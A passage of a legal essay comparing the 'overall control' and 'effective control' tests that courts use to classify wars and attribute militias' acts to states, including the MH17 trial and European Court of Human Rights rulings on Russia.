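Germain Katanga, a militia leader on the other side of the same war, was the next of these defendants to be judged, in 2014. According to the ICRC's *ICC, The Prosecutor v. Germain Katanga*, the parties agreed that Uganda had exercised authority in Ituri as an occupying power. The majority accepted the overall control test without discussion. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert, dissenting, thought the choice between overall and effective control "far from settled" and found too little evidence to classify the conflict beyond reasonable doubt. The judges who tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, the Congolese rebel leader, also applied overall control without explanation.

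In 2019 the judges who tried Bosco Ntaganda, a commander in Lubanga's militia, applied the overall control test. They acknowledged that the International Court of Justice had a different test, but justified their choice only by pointing to the three earlier trial chambers. They found that Rwanda had supplied the UPC with weapons and ammunition and had been involved in its activities to some degree. They could not conclude beyond reasonable doubt that this amounted to overall control, so they classified the conflict as internal.

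This reasoning effectively makes the defence prove that the war was international, because it requires proof of foreign control beyond reasonable doubt. But a prosecutor who charges a crime that exists only in internal wars has to prove that the war was internal. If the evidence leaves a real possibility that a foreign state controlled the militia, the prosecutor has not done so, and the accused should benefit from the doubt. The result can be defended if one assumes that the judges thought the evidence about Rwanda too weak to raise a reasonable doubt.

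The looser test had helped prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal, but in Ntaganda's case it could help the defence. It could also help the defence at the Special Court for Sierra Leone, where judges in an earlier trial had rejected the argument that Liberia controlled the rebels. In 2012 the judges trying Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, found that he had supplied the rebels with arms, men and operational support and had planned an attack on the capital, Freetown, with one of their commanders. This looks very much like overall control, and one of the judges asked the prosecution about it during closing arguments. The prosecution replied that Taylor had acted in a private capacity and in breach of his duties as president. This answer is weak, because a president who uses the state's officials and resources for a secret war is still acting as an organ of the state. The judges classified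 the war as internal without discussing the point.

### The evidence about Donetsk

On 17 July 2014 a Buk anti-aircraft missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Ukraine transferred its jurisdiction to the Netherlands, and Dutch prosecutors charged four men who held positions in the Donetsk People's Republic (DPR), a separatist organisation fighting the Ukrainian army. They were Igor Girkin, its defence minister; Sergey Dubinskiy, his deputy and head of intelligence; Oleg Pulatov; and Leonid Kharchenko. None of them attended the trial, and only Pulatov had lawyers there. On 17 November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted all but Pulatov and sentenced them to life in prison.

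Before considering whether the accused were guilty, the court had to decide whether the Netherlands was allowed to prosecute them. Members of a state's armed forces who fight in an international war and follow the laws of war cannot be prosecuted for ordinary acts of fighting. This protection, called combatant immunity, does not exist in internal wars. None of the accused had claimed it, but the judges raised the question themselves because immunity would have ended the prosecution.

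Bamnios's *The Netherlands/Ukraine, Classification of the Situation and Combatant Status (2014)* reproduces this part of the judgment. The judges first found that the fighting between Ukraine and the DPR was intense and organised enough to count as an internal war. They then asked whether Russia had overall control of the DPR, which would make the war international.

Unlike the judges in Lubanga's trial, the MH17 judges had recordings of the leaders' telephone calls. In one, from 16 May 2014, Alexander Borodai said that Moscow had surprised him and that he was to become the DPR's prime minister, and he soon did. Other calls concerned ministerial candidates who needed Moscow's approval. From 20 June until August, Borodai was in almost daily contact with Vladislav Surkov, then a close adviser to President Putin. In an interview, Borodai called Surkov "our man in the Kremlin". Girkin had served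 in Russia's FSB security service, and Dubinskiy in its military intelligence agency, the GRU.

The judges also found that Russia had provided money, men, training and weapons. The DPR's former minister of culture said that Borodai passed his ministers' requests for arms to the GRU and that the arms crossed the border illegally once the GRU had approved them. It was not always clear from the calls whether a shipment or training camp came from the Russian state or from private backers. The judges could not tell whether the DPR's Russian leaders had come as volunteers, as several of them claimed, or on their government's orders.

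They gave particular weight to coordination and instructions:

- On 4 July a DPR commander said that Moscow did not want the town of Sloviansk to be surrendered.
- On 10 July a DPR leader reported that he had received an order in Moscow to form a Cossack regiment.
- On 11 July, according to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), Surkov told Borodai that the people in charge of "this whole military story" were making preparations and intended to speed things up.
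- On 16 July Dubinskiy, whose men were under fire, said he had marked positions on a map that would go to Moscow.
- On 21 July, four days after the crash, Borodai telephoned a Russian number and asked for "the boss", because he needed instructions about the aircraft's black box and about what to tell the press. Borodai held the highest office in the DPR, so the judges inferred that the boss was a Russian official.

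Sloviansk fits this list least easily, because Girkin disobeyed by abandoning the town. He explained in an interview that Russia had not sent the support he needed. A court looking for effective control of that operation would treat his disobedience as evidence against such control. It matters less under overall control, because a state can help to run a military campaign even if commanders sometimes disobey it. The last call is evidence of how the two sides dealt with each other in general, but does not prove anything about who ordered the missile launch.

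Pulatov's lawyers argued that much of the evidence had come from Ukraine's security service, an interested party. The judges answered that the prosecutors had always acknowledged the source of such material and had taken steps to verify it.

The judges concluded that Russia had overall control of the DPR from mid-May 2014 until at least the crash, which made the war international. Like the judges in Lubanga's case, they distinguished between control of an armed group and a state's direct use of force. But they used Russian shelling across the border as evidence of control, because the calls suggested that Russia and the DPR were coordinating their attacks.

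### Why the accused had no immunity

Overall control made combatant immunity possible but was not enough to establish it for the accused. Under Article 43 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on international wars, a state's armed forces include groups "under a command responsible to" that state. The judges held that overall control does not prove such a relationship. Russia would also have had to accept the DPR as part of its forces and take responsibility for its fighters. Russia denied any involvement, and the accused had publicly denied belonging to the Russian army. The accused therefore had no right to fight, so the judges did not need to decide whether shooting down an airliner could ever comply with the laws of war.

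The prosecutors had put much the same distinction to the court. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation in the accused* explains that overall control establishes what kind of war is being fought, while the separate requirement of "belonging to" a party establishes who may claim a soldier's status. To meet that requirement, the fighters' relationship with the party must be visible to the enemy, because otherwise nobody knows which state must answer for them and pay for the damage they do. When investigators asked the public in 2019 who had given Girkin his orders, he replied online that he had run his own staff and led the fighting himself, which made it hard for him to claim a Russian soldier's immunity.

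The Tadić Appeals Chamber had treated a group under overall control as an organ of the state, whereas the Hague judges found that Russia controlled the DPR but that the DPR was not part of Russia's armed forces. Their view prevents a government from secretly sponsoring a militia and then claiming a soldier's privileges for its members, but it also lets a state's denials determine the legal position of other people. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance, which the prosecutors quoted, is more flexible because it accepts tacit agreement, or conduct that makes clear whom a group is fighting for. Under that approach, the judges would have had to weigh Russia's denials against the evidence of its conduct that they had accepted.

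The finding of overall control made no difference to the accused, because immunity from prosecution was not available in an internal war and they did not qualify for it in an international one. The finding attracted attention mainly for what it implied about Russia.

The judges did not claim to decide Russia's responsibility. As Just Security's *Dutch Court in Life Sentences Russia Had Overall Control of Forces* points out, states are immune in foreign courts, so a domestic criminal trial cannot settle another state's liability. Nobody appealed, so the verdict became final without a higher Dutch court reviewing its reasoning. The judges took their definition of armed conflict from the Yugoslavia tribunal, and EJIL:Talk! (2022), an international law blog, reads their words on control as a direct reference to Tadić. They applied that test without arguing why it should be preferred to the International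 Court of Justice's.

Musmeci's *The "MH17" judgment and its legal implications* considers the finding alongside Ukraine's case against Russia at the International Court of Justice. Overall control would not have been enough there to attribute the missile launch to Russia. Ukraine would have needed to show effective control, meaning that Russia controlled the operation in which the missile was fired. Neither test would be needed if a court with authority over Russia found that the launcher's crew were members of the Russian armed forces, because the launch would then be the act of a state organ. The judges in the MH17 trial did not know who had operated the launcher but, according to Just Security, assumed that they were members of those forces. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled on Russia's responsibility for MH17 under the European Convention on Human Rights.

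### The Red Cross position

Most wars never come before a court. The ICRC's *How is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024) says that no central authority decides whether a war is international. The parties have to decide for themselves, and the ICRC makes its own assessment, which it normally shares with them. The ICRC needs this assessment because it has a legal right to visit prisoners of war in an international war, but can only offer its services in an internal one.

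The ICRC uses overall control to decide when foreign support for an armed group makes the whole conflict international. If a foreign army fights alongside rebels it does not control, the ICRC applies the rules for international wars between the two states and the rules for internal wars between the government and the rebels. The judges in Lubanga's case treated Uganda's intervention the same way.

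The ICRC's 2024 paper also states that only acts attributable to a state can start an international war. So if a militia's fighting makes a war international because a foreign state has overall control of the militia, overall control must be enough to attribute the fighting to that state. This leads back towards the single test of the Tadić judgment.

Effective control is also impractical for classifying wars. It applies to one operation at a time, so a conflict could switch between internal and international as the sponsor's involvement in each attack changed. Soldiers and camp guards could not follow rules that changed in this way. But a court could accept this argument about classification and still require effective control before holding a state responsible for a massacre.

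The ICRC published the first of its revised commentaries on the Geneva Conventions in 2016 and the volume on the Fourth Convention, which covers civilians, in 2025. According to the ICRC's *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (2026), that volume kept most of the earlier text on common Article 3, the basic rule for internal wars.

Unlike the ICRC, New Zealand uses effective control to classify conflicts in its manual on the law of armed conflict, so its armed forces could treat a war as internal when the International Criminal Court would call it international.

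## The European Court of Human Rights: control over territory

When the European Court of Human Rights asks whether a state had "effective control" abroad, it usually means control over territory. Article 1 of the European Convention requires each state to secure the treaty's rights to everyone within its jurisdiction, and jurisdiction normally stops at the border. The main exception applies when a state controls part of another country, usually through military action. A second applies when a state's agents hold power over someone abroad, such as a prisoner.

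Jurisdiction and attribution are separate questions, and a claimant has to succeed on both. In Banković (2001), the Court rejected a complaint about a NATO airstrike on the FRY because the victims were not within the jurisdiction of the states that took part. It did not decide whose act the bombing was. Jurisdiction can also exist without attribution. If a burglar robs a house in a town that a foreign army occupies, the occupying state may owe the householder protection from burglars, but the burglary is not its own act.

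### Northern Cyprus

In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), on which the Tadić Appeals Chamber later relied, the Court did not separate the question of Turkey's responsibility from the question of its jurisdiction. Turkey had more than 30,000 soldiers on active duty in northern Cyprus, according to the case summary *Loizidou v Turkey (Merits)*, and the judges took their presence as proof that Turkey controlled the area. That control made Turkey responsible for the local administration's acts, and so the people affected by those acts came within Turkey's jurisdiction.

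One would expect a court to establish jurisdiction before responsibility. In a dissent published with the judgment, Judge Gölcüklü wrote that the central problem was "the question of jurisdiction and responsibility" and that the majority had not resolved it. Judge Bernhardt's objection was more practical. In an extract reproduced by the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, he wrote that a border guarded by UN forces kept Greek Cypriots from their homes.

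The Court explained its rule more fully in *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001). A state with effective control over an area must secure the whole range of Convention rights there, and it is liable for violations as it would be at home. The Court reasoned that people in northern Cyprus had these rights before the Turkish army arrived, and that Cyprus could no longer protect those rights there, so if Turkey had no duty to protect them, nobody would have had one.

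This reasoning aims to close a gap in protection, so it did not matter who had given which order. It also limits the rule. The European Court of Human Rights (2022) noted in a later decision that it had never found this kind of jurisdiction over territory outside the member states of the Council of Europe, the Court's parent organisation.

But a gap in protection does not explain why the acts of a separate administration should count as Turkey's own. Talmon's *The Responsibility of Outside Powers for Acts of Secessionist Entities* records one answer, which Commissioner Rozakis gave in 1999 when the European Commission of Human Rights was examining the case. He wrote that the northern authorities were Turkish authorities by a legal fiction.

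### Transdniestria

Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia (2004) concerned Transdniestria, a breakaway strip of Moldova where Russia kept troops. The separatist authorities had detained, ill-treated and convicted four Moldovan nationals, and the Court held that both Moldova and Russia had violated the Convention. It said that what Russian soldiers did to the men, at a time when Russia was collaborating with the separatists, was "capable of engaging responsibility for the acts of that regime". The Court thus reasoned from Russia's own conduct to its responsibility for the separatists' acts, a step the International Court of Justice takes less readily.

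Russia raised this difference in *Case of Catan and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2012), a case about schools that the Transdniestrian authorities had closed for teaching in the Latin alphabet. Russia argued that the European Court could find effective control only if the Transdniestrian government was an organ of the Russian state under the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment. The European Court replied that the International Court of Justice had been deciding when a group's conduct is attributable to a state. The European Court was deciding whether the pupils and their parents came within Russia's jurisdiction, and it said it had never equated the test for jurisdiction with the test for a state's responsibility.

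The reply is correct, but once the Court had distinguished jurisdiction from attribution, it needed a separate test for attribution and did not state one. It still held Russia responsible for the treatment of the schools, although it accepted that there was no evidence that Russian officials were directly involved.

In its 2022 decision on eastern Ukraine, the Court said that it would hold a state responsible only for acts attributable to that state, even in an area the state controls. It reasoned that a state is always responsible for its local administrations within its own borders, and that an area under its effective control abroad is legally no different from its own territory. The Court concluded that the acts of local administrations there are also "automatically attributable" to the state. On this reasoning, a finding that the state controls the area establishes both jurisdiction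 and attribution for the acts of the local administration.

### Control in eastern Ukraine

In that decision the Court had to decide which complaints by Ukraine and the Netherlands against Russia it could examine. Most of them depended on whether Russia controlled the areas that the DPR and its neighbour, the self-declared Luhansk People's Republic (LPR), had seized in 2014. Russia denied having sent any troops there. It thought it "quite likely" that some soldiers had gone in a personal capacity, and said it could not monitor every soldier's travels. The judges found it implausible that entire units had taken leave at the same time and gone to the same battlefield. They also inferred that Russian soldiers needed permission to travel abroad, and that even those on leave had therefore gone with their superiors' approval.

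The Court found beyond reasonable doubt that Russian military personnel had been active in the region since April 2014, some of them in command of separatist units. But it could not tell how many there were before a large deployment at the battle of Ilovaisk in August. Unlike the troops in northern Cyprus, these soldiers were not enough on their own to prove control of the area from the start, so the Court turned to Russia's support for the separatists:

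- **Military strategy.** Separatist leaders reported to Moscow on the fighting, and the intercepted calls indicated that they were to obey Moscow when the two sides disagreed.
- **Weapons.** The separatists might have captured their early weapons from Ukrainian forces, as Russia suggested, but this could not explain a steady flow of increasingly sophisticated equipment over the following years.
- **Artillery.** In an intercepted call on 23 July 2014, a separatist asked whether the artillery was active and made clear that he meant "the Russian artillery".
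- **Politics.** Moscow approved the DPR's ministers in May 2014, and a month later Surkov received a list of every post in its parliament, including the maintenance staff.
- **Money.** Ukraine stopped paying pensions in separatist areas in the summer of 2014, and some payments resumed that autumn through the separatists. Russia said that local taxes funded them but produced no evidence of tax collection. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Questions of Extraterritorial Jurisdiction in Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia*, the Court concluded that Russia's economic support was significant.

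The Court did not accept everything Ukraine alleged. It found too little evidence that Russia had trained separatists who were not its own soldiers, and it noted that Ukraine had produced few witnesses to the shelling across the border. It could not settle whether investigators can trace shells from their craters, and relied partly on the intercepted calls instead.

The Court also drew conclusions from what Russia refused to disclose. Russia said that the number of its troops near the border was secret. The judges pointed out that Russia had given exact figures for its forces in an earlier case about Georgia, and that it could have submitted a summary or removed the sensitive passages. They inferred that the numbers were broadly what Ukraine and the Netherlands claimed. The International Court of Justice had been much more cautious about drawing such inferences in 2007, when Serbia blacked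 out parts of its defence council's records. The two courts could therefore reach different outcomes on the same facts, even if they applied the same legal test.

The Dutch judges who tried the MH17 suspects had many of the same phone calls but could not tell whether the DPR's Russian leaders had come as volunteers. The European Court found that Girkin and Borodai were members of the Russian military acting on Russian instructions. The courts may have differed partly because a criminal court cannot hold a government's silence against an individual defendant. Gulf News' *European rights court rules Ukraine, MH-17 cases against Russia are admissible* reported that the European Court's finding "mirrors" the Dutch finding of overall control. But the Dutch judges were asking whether Russia helped to run the DPR's military campaign, while the European judges were asking who controlled the territory.

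The Court dated Russia's control of the territory from 11 May 2014, the day of the separatists' "referendums" on independence. A&O Shearman's *Future claims against Russia* explains that the decision covered the period up to the hearing on 26 January 2022. The invasion began less than a month later, and the Court extended the period in its judgment on the merits.

| Date | What the Court found |
|---|---|
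| April 2014 | Russian military personnel were active in eastern Ukraine |
| 11 May 2014 | Russia had effective control over the separatist areas, and the separatists acted as its organs |
| August 2014, at the latest | Russia deployed troops on a large scale |
| 24 February 2022 onwards | Russia also had effective control over other areas for as long as its own army held them |
| 16 September 2022 | Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention, and the Court's jurisdiction ended |

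### The separatists as organs of Russia

Russia did not take part in the later stage of the case. In the merits judgment, *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (9 July 2025), the judges unanimously held Russia responsible for widespread abuses, according to the Council of Europe's *The ECHR holds Russia accountable for widespread abuses of human rights*.

Russia's own soldiers were state organs, so attributing their acts was simple. For the separatists, the Court explained the earlier finding in terms much closer to those of the International Court of Justice, rather than repeating that the acts of a local administration in a controlled area are automatically attributable. It found that the separatists were "completely dependent" on Russia's military, political and economic support and were "a mere instrument" of it, which made them de facto organs of Russia under Article 4 of the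 ILC Articles from 11 May 2014. The Court justified this complete dependence test, as the International Court of Justice had in 2007, by the danger of fictitious independence. After Russia formally absorbed the separatists into its army, they were its organs in law as well, and the Court saw no need to decide when that had happened.

The change of reasoning helped with the separatists' attacks on places that Ukraine still held. The separatists did not administer those places and Russia did not control them, so it would have been hard to attribute the attacks to Russia on the basis of territorial control.

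It is less certain that the International Court of Justice would have found complete dependence on this evidence. In 2007 it counted disagreements over strategy against such a finding for the VRS, and there were signs of disagreement in eastern Ukraine too. Russia told the European Court that President Putin had publicly asked the separatists to postpone their referendums and that they had gone ahead anyway. Girkin also abandoned Sloviansk against orders. The European Court nevertheless concluded that Russia had "wholly devised" the separatists' military strategy and tactics. The facts may explain some of this difference, since Russian officers had commanded separatist units from the beginning, whereas the International Court of Justice had no proof that the VRS's officers belonged to the FRY's army.

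### The missile that hit MH17

The European Court held Russia responsible for shooting down flight MH17. According to Newser's *European Court*, citing the New York Times, the judges found that either a member of the Russian crew or a separatist had fired the missile, and that they did not need to decide which. If both are organs of Russia, the launch is Russia's act in either case. But under the effective control test, the claim could depend on who fired the missile.

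The Court held that firing the missile was not a lawful act of war and breached the right to life. Russia had committed a separate breach by failing to take measures to reduce the danger to airliners flying over the region. It had also investigated the crash badly, disclosed fabricated information, and refused the international investigators' requests for legal assistance. The Court held that the continuing suffering of the victims' relatives amounted to inhuman treatment. The Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025) attributes that suffering to Russia's denials and its obstruction of the investigations, and counts 196 Dutch nationals among the dead. The Court postponed its decision on compensation.

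### Two meanings of "effective control"

The Court also had to decide whether people in Ukrainian-held towns came within Russia's jurisdiction when Russian or separatist forces shelled them. In 2021, in Georgia v. Russia (II), it had held that Russia had no jurisdiction over people affected by the five days of active fighting in August 2008, because armies struggling for an area "in a context of chaos" do not control it. In 2025 it distinguished that case because Russia had carefully planned its attacks in Ukraine over eight years to take territory. It concluded that Russia had therefore assumed some responsibility for the people it attacked and exercised authority and control over them as individuals, although it did not have effective control of the places where they lived.

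The distinction is not very convincing, since armies usually plan even short attacks. The Court openly gave another reason, which was that the invasion of one member state by another required it to "reflect anew" on how it used its powers.

The phrase "effective control" in this part of the judgment can easily mislead. Suppose separatist gunners shelled Avdiivka, a town in Ukrainian hands, in early 2017 on orders from Russian officers. Under the International Court of Justice's test, Russia would have had effective control because it directed the operation. Under the European Court's test, it would not, because Ukraine held the town. A reader who knows only the first test could see the 2025 judgment's finding that the attacks took place without "effective control" and wrongly conclude that the European Court doubted whether Russia was behind them.

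In Catan, the Court found that Russia had effective control over Transdniestria when the local authorities closed schools there, but it did not find that Russia had directed the closures.

### Do the European rulings conflict with the 2007 judgment?

On one view, the European Court and the International Court of Justice do not conflict, because they were answering different questions. The European Court took this position in Catan, and Milanović takes a similar view of Loizidou. The European Convention requires a state to secure people's rights, which can include protecting them from private individuals. A state that controls a region can therefore violate the Convention by failing to restrain the local authorities, even if their acts are not its own. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly, though under a different treaty, when it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent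 genocide. The European Court's 2025 judgment also supports this view, since it attributed the separatists' acts to Russia through complete dependence and Article 4.

The other view is that the European Court has its own test of attribution, looser than either of the International Court of Justice's. Talmon took this view in 2009, and the 2022 decision has strengthened his case because the words "automatically attributable" concern attribution, not jurisdiction. That rule requires neither complete dependence nor effective control of particular acts. The clearest contrast is the International Court of Justice's treatment of Ituri, where Uganda's occupation made it responsible for failing to prevent abuses by other armed groups but did not make the abuses its own acts.

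The second view is right about the 2022 reasoning, but the conflict is narrower than it looks. If one accepts the European Court's findings of fact, both tests give the same result for eastern Ukraine. Catan is harder to reconcile, because even if the Transdniestrian authorities could not have survived without Russia, that alone would probably not satisfy the International Court of Justice, just as the VRS's reliance on Belgrade did not.

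The European Court could defend automatic attribution as a special rule for the Convention. In 2007 the International Court of Justice accepted that states can create special rules of attribution if they do so clearly. But Article 1 of the Convention refers only to jurisdiction, and the judges derived the rule about local administrations by interpreting it. The analogy with a state's own territory is also imperfect. A town council at home is legally part of the state, which can usually pass laws to change the council's powers or replace its members, while a separatist government may depend on a foreign army and still make some decisions for itself.

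The Court could have avoided the conflict by holding the controlling state responsible only for its own failure to secure people's rights. The claimant would still win in most cases, but the state could argue that it had done what it reasonably could to restrain the local authorities, a defence that automatic attribution rules out.

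## What kept the disagreement within limits

When the European Court ruled on eastern Ukraine in 2025, 26 years after the Tadić appeal, international courts still had no common test for attributing an armed group's acts to a state. In the first years after Tadić, two presidents of the International Court of Justice warned that such disagreements threatened the unity of international law, but the practical harm has been smaller than they feared.

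### The presidents' warnings

Stephen Schwebel, the Court's president in 1999, addressed the UN General Assembly about three months after the Tadić appeal judgment. He welcomed the new tribunals but warned that they might produce "substantial conflict" among themselves and draw cases away from his own court. According to Koskenniemi and Leino (2002), in *Fragmentation of International Law? Postmodern Anxieties*, he said neither had happened yet. He suggested letting other international tribunals ask the Court for non-binding advisory opinions on legal questions important to the unity of the law.

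His successor, Gilbert Guillaume, was blunter a year later. *Address by H.E. Judge Gilbert Guillaume* (2000) uses the Tadić judgment as its main example of what was going wrong. Guillaume said that the Yugoslavia tribunal had disregarded the 1986 judgment and that, whatever one thought of overall control, the contradiction was "clear evidence of the risks to the cohesiveness of international law".

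Guillaume gave the Assembly's legal committee a fuller account the next day, in a speech published as *The Proliferation of International Judicial Bodies* (2000). He argued that when several courts can hear a dispute, the claimant will pick the one whose case law suits it, which lawyers call forum shopping. Judges who measure their court's worth by its caseload might then tailor their decisions to attract claimants. He conceded that courts were trying to stay consistent. By his count, about 15 judgments of his own court, the International Court of Justice, referred to decisions of other courts, and the Yugoslavia tribunal had cited his court several times. But he did not think judges' good sense would be enough.

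Guillaume considered turning his court into a court of appeal from the others but doubted that states had the political will for it. He therefore took up Schwebel's proposal, under which the Security Council could request an advisory opinion from his court when the Yugoslavia tribunal asked it to, and the General Assembly could make such requests for courts outside the UN, such as the future International Criminal Court. European Community law already had a comparable procedure, in which national courts referred questions to the European Court of Justice.

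Other tribunals showed no interest in Guillaume's proposal. Rosalyn Higgins, a judge on his own court, objected that it tried to restore an old order and ignored why states had created the new courts. Koskenniemi and Leino cite the precedent of the International Labour Organization, which had been able to refer disputes about its constitution to the International Court of Justice since 1946 but had never done so by 2002.

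The Court's presidents were almost alone in their anxiety. Most academics who wrote about the new courts thought the problem minor or even welcomed the variety. Jonathan Charney, who had written more on the subject than anyone, saw different approaches to the same question as a healthy level of experimentation. Koskenniemi and Leino read the presidents' speeches as a defence of the Court's own position. Guillaume had complained that specialised courts favour their own disciplines, and they answered that this was equally true of his court, whose discipline was diplomacy between states. His address to the Assembly gives them some support, because he also used it to ask for more money, pointing out that the Yugoslavia tribunal had roughly ten times his court's budget and a registry of some 800 people against 61.

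Judges who warn about conflicting rulings can be right about the danger even if they have an interest in the outcome. The stronger argument against their warning is that international courts were never unified, because other courts had always been free to ignore the International Court of Justice. This argument does not assume that reasonable judges will reconcile their rulings. In Tadić, the Yugoslavia tribunal could have distinguished the International Court's 1986 judgment, but that would have left the effective control test in place and protected governments that fight through others. On this view, the tribunal wanted a conflict, so the goodwill of judges cannot fully explain why the conflict stayed small.

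### Čelebići and the commentary on Article 8

Defendants soon tried to exploit the disagreement between the courts. Men tried for crimes at Čelebići, a camp in central Bosnia where forces on the Bosnian government's side held Bosnian Serbs, argued on appeal that the Yugoslavia tribunal had to follow the International Court of Justice because that court was the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. In February 2001 the Appeals Chamber rejected the argument, saying that the tribunal was an autonomous judicial body and that there was no hierarchy between the two. It kept the overall control test but accepted that it could not ignore the need for consistency with the general state of the law. It quoted Judge Shahabuddeen's remark in a Rwanda tribunal case that the value of consistency "does not stop at the frontiers of the Tribunal".

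In October 2000 Zoran Žigić, who was on trial for crimes at Omarska and other camps, applied to have his trial suspended until the International Court of Justice had decided Bosnia's case. The trial judges refused that December. They said that the Court dealt with the responsibility of states while they dealt with that of individuals, and that any contradiction was speculation. Had they agreed, the trial would have been suspended for more than six years. Their answer was hard to reconcile with paragraph 104 of the Tadić judgment, in which their own Appeals Chamber had insisted that the test of control must be the same for both purposes.

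The International Law Commission adopted its commentary on Article 8 later in 2001. It wrote that a state is responsible for private conduct only if it "directed or controlled the specific operation" and the conduct was an integral part of that operation, which is close to the 1986 test. The Commission noted that the Tadić majority had disapproved of the 1986 approach, but it did not say that the majority was wrong. It said that the legal issues and the facts were different, since the tribunal tried individuals and had been deciding which rules of humanitarian law applied. The majority had denied in paragraph 104 that this difference mattered, and the Commission did not address the denial.

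### The 2006 fragmentation study

Koskenniemi returned to the two rulings in the study of fragmentation that he finalised for the International Law Commission in 2006. He separated disagreements about what a general rule means from two other kinds of conflict. In the first, a court claims an exception to the general rule. In 1988, for example, the European Court of Human Rights struck down a condition that Switzerland had attached when it joined the European Convention, and held Switzerland to the treaty anyway, which is not how treaties normally work. In the second, two specialised bodies of law compete. In a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, judges at the World Trade Organization concluded that the precautionary principle, which favours caution about uncertain risks, did not bind them, whatever its status in environmental law.

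Koskenniemi placed Nicaragua and Tadić among the disagreements about a general rule. In Tadić, the tribunal had tried to replace the effective control test for everybody, not to claim a special rule for Yugoslavia or an exception to the test. This makes the conflict harder to solve by ordinary legal technique. Lawyers often reconcile two rules by giving priority to the more specific one, but that does not help when two courts read the same rule differently.

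To show why such a conflict might matter, he imagined two courts applying the general law on title to territory and awarding the same piece of land to different states. Neither state could then be confident that others would recognise what it did there. He wrote that people and governments can no longer predict how official bodies will treat their conduct, and that their rights depend on which court hears the case. In a national system, a higher court would settle the matter on appeal. Internationally, he wrote, either states adopt a new rule or the courts coordinate their case law. He added that such a conflict need not always be a problem, and noted that some commentators thought the facts of the two cases were different enough that there was no conflict at all.

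The International Law Commission's study group was more optimistic in its collective summary, *Conclusions of the work of the Study Group* (2006). It wrote that the problems of fragmentation were not altogether new and that lawyers could handle them with the techniques they had always used. One of these is harmonisation, under which lawyers should interpret several rules on one issue, as far as possible, as a single set of compatible obligations. But the Commission had deliberately left the relations between courts to the courts themselves, and Koskenniemi described conflicts like the one between Nicaragua and Tadić as strictly speaking outside his study. The group's optimism therefore applies better to conflicts between rules than to rival interpretations of one rule.

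Harmonisation describes part of what happened next. The study quotes the legal scholar Christopher Borgen's warning that the technique "may resolve apparent conflicts; it cannot resolve genuine conflicts". In 2007 the International Court of Justice accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying wars, which removed the apparent part of its conflict with the tribunal. The genuine conflict, over when a militia's crimes are a state's own acts, remained.

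### The cases compared

| Court and case | Year | Question asked | Test used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, Nicaragua v. United States | 1986 | Were the contras' violations acts of the United States? | Complete dependence, then effective control | No attribution; the United States responsible for its own support |
| Yugoslavia tribunal, Tadić appeal | 1999 | Was the war in Bosnia still international after the JNA withdrew? | Overall control | Yes; convictions for grave breaches |
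| Yugoslavia tribunal, Čelebići appeal | 2001 | Was the same war international? | Overall control | Yes |
| International Court of Justice, Congo v. Uganda | 2005 | Were the acts of Bemba's rebels Uganda's? | Left open for lack of evidence of control | No attribution; Uganda responsible for its own support |
| International Court of Justice, Bosnia v. Serbia | 2007 | Was the Srebrenica genocide an act of Serbia? | Complete dependence, then effective control | No attribution; Serbia in breach of the duty to prevent |
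| International Criminal Court, Lubanga trial | 2012 | Did Uganda or Rwanda control the militias in Ituri? | Overall control | Not proved; the militias' war internal |
| European Court of Human Rights, Catan | 2012 | Did Russia owe duties to pupils in Transdniestria? | Effective control over territory | Yes; Russia responsible for the treatment of the schools |
| District Court of The Hague, MH17 trial | 2022 | Was the war in eastern Ukraine international? | Overall control | Yes, but no immunity for the accused |
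| European Court of Human Rights, Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia | 2025 | Were the separatists' acts Russia's? | Complete dependence | Yes; Russia responsible |

Six things might explain why the conflict between the tests did so little harm:

- Courts could separate the character of a war from a state's responsibility for crimes committed in it.
- The Yugoslavia tribunal did not need its general statement about state responsibility in order to convict Tadić.
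- A codifying body, the International Law Commission, supported one reading of the law.
- The International Court of Justice accepted the tribunal's findings of fact.
- States that escaped attribution still answered for breaking other duties.
- No state received contradictory orders.

### Separate questions and an unnecessary statement

Čelebići is the clearest example of how classifying a war can be separated from attributing crimes to a state. The accused belonged to the Bosnian government's side and their victims were Serbs. To convict them of grave breaches, the judges had to find that the war was international, and they did so because the FRY had overall control of the VRS. But the VRS had not committed these crimes, so no court could have attributed them to the FRY under any test. The finding about control served only to classify the war.

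The trials of Lubanga and the MH17 suspects are similar, though less clear-cut, because the judges in both ruled on whether a war was international and did not claim to decide whether a foreign state was responsible. The two questions are not completely separate, however. In Tadić the victims also had to be in the hands of a foreign state, and the Appeals Chamber found that they were by treating the VRS as an organ of the FRY. Separating the questions also does not reconcile the European Court's 2022 statement, that the acts of local administrations in a controlled area are automatically attributable to the controlling state, with the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment, because both courts were answering the same question.

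The disagreement also stayed limited because the Commission and the Court chose to separate the questions. In 2000 Guillaume told the General Assembly that the Tadić judgment had broadened the circumstances in which a state is responsible for what happens abroad, which was a fair account of what the Appeals Chamber had written. But the Commission in 2001 and the Court in 2007 treated the tribunal as having answered a different question, which reduced the conflict.

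The ICJ could easily reject the tribunal's statement on state responsibility without casting doubt on anyone's conviction, because Tadić's guilt did not depend on whether the FRY was legally responsible for anything. Several lawyers complained at the time that the tribunal had addressed a question it did not need to decide. Koskenniemi and Leino quote Marco Sassòli and Laura Olson, who wrote that the tribunal "often rushes ahead" to clarify every legal issue it can, while other courts decide only what they must. Karin Oellers-Frahm went further and thought the tribunal had exceeded its powers.

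The European cases support this explanation by contrast. In Catan, the judges had to connect the school closures to Russia to hold Russia responsible, so the connection was not an aside. Catan is also the European ruling that is hardest to reconcile with the 2007 judgment.

### Codification and agreement on the facts

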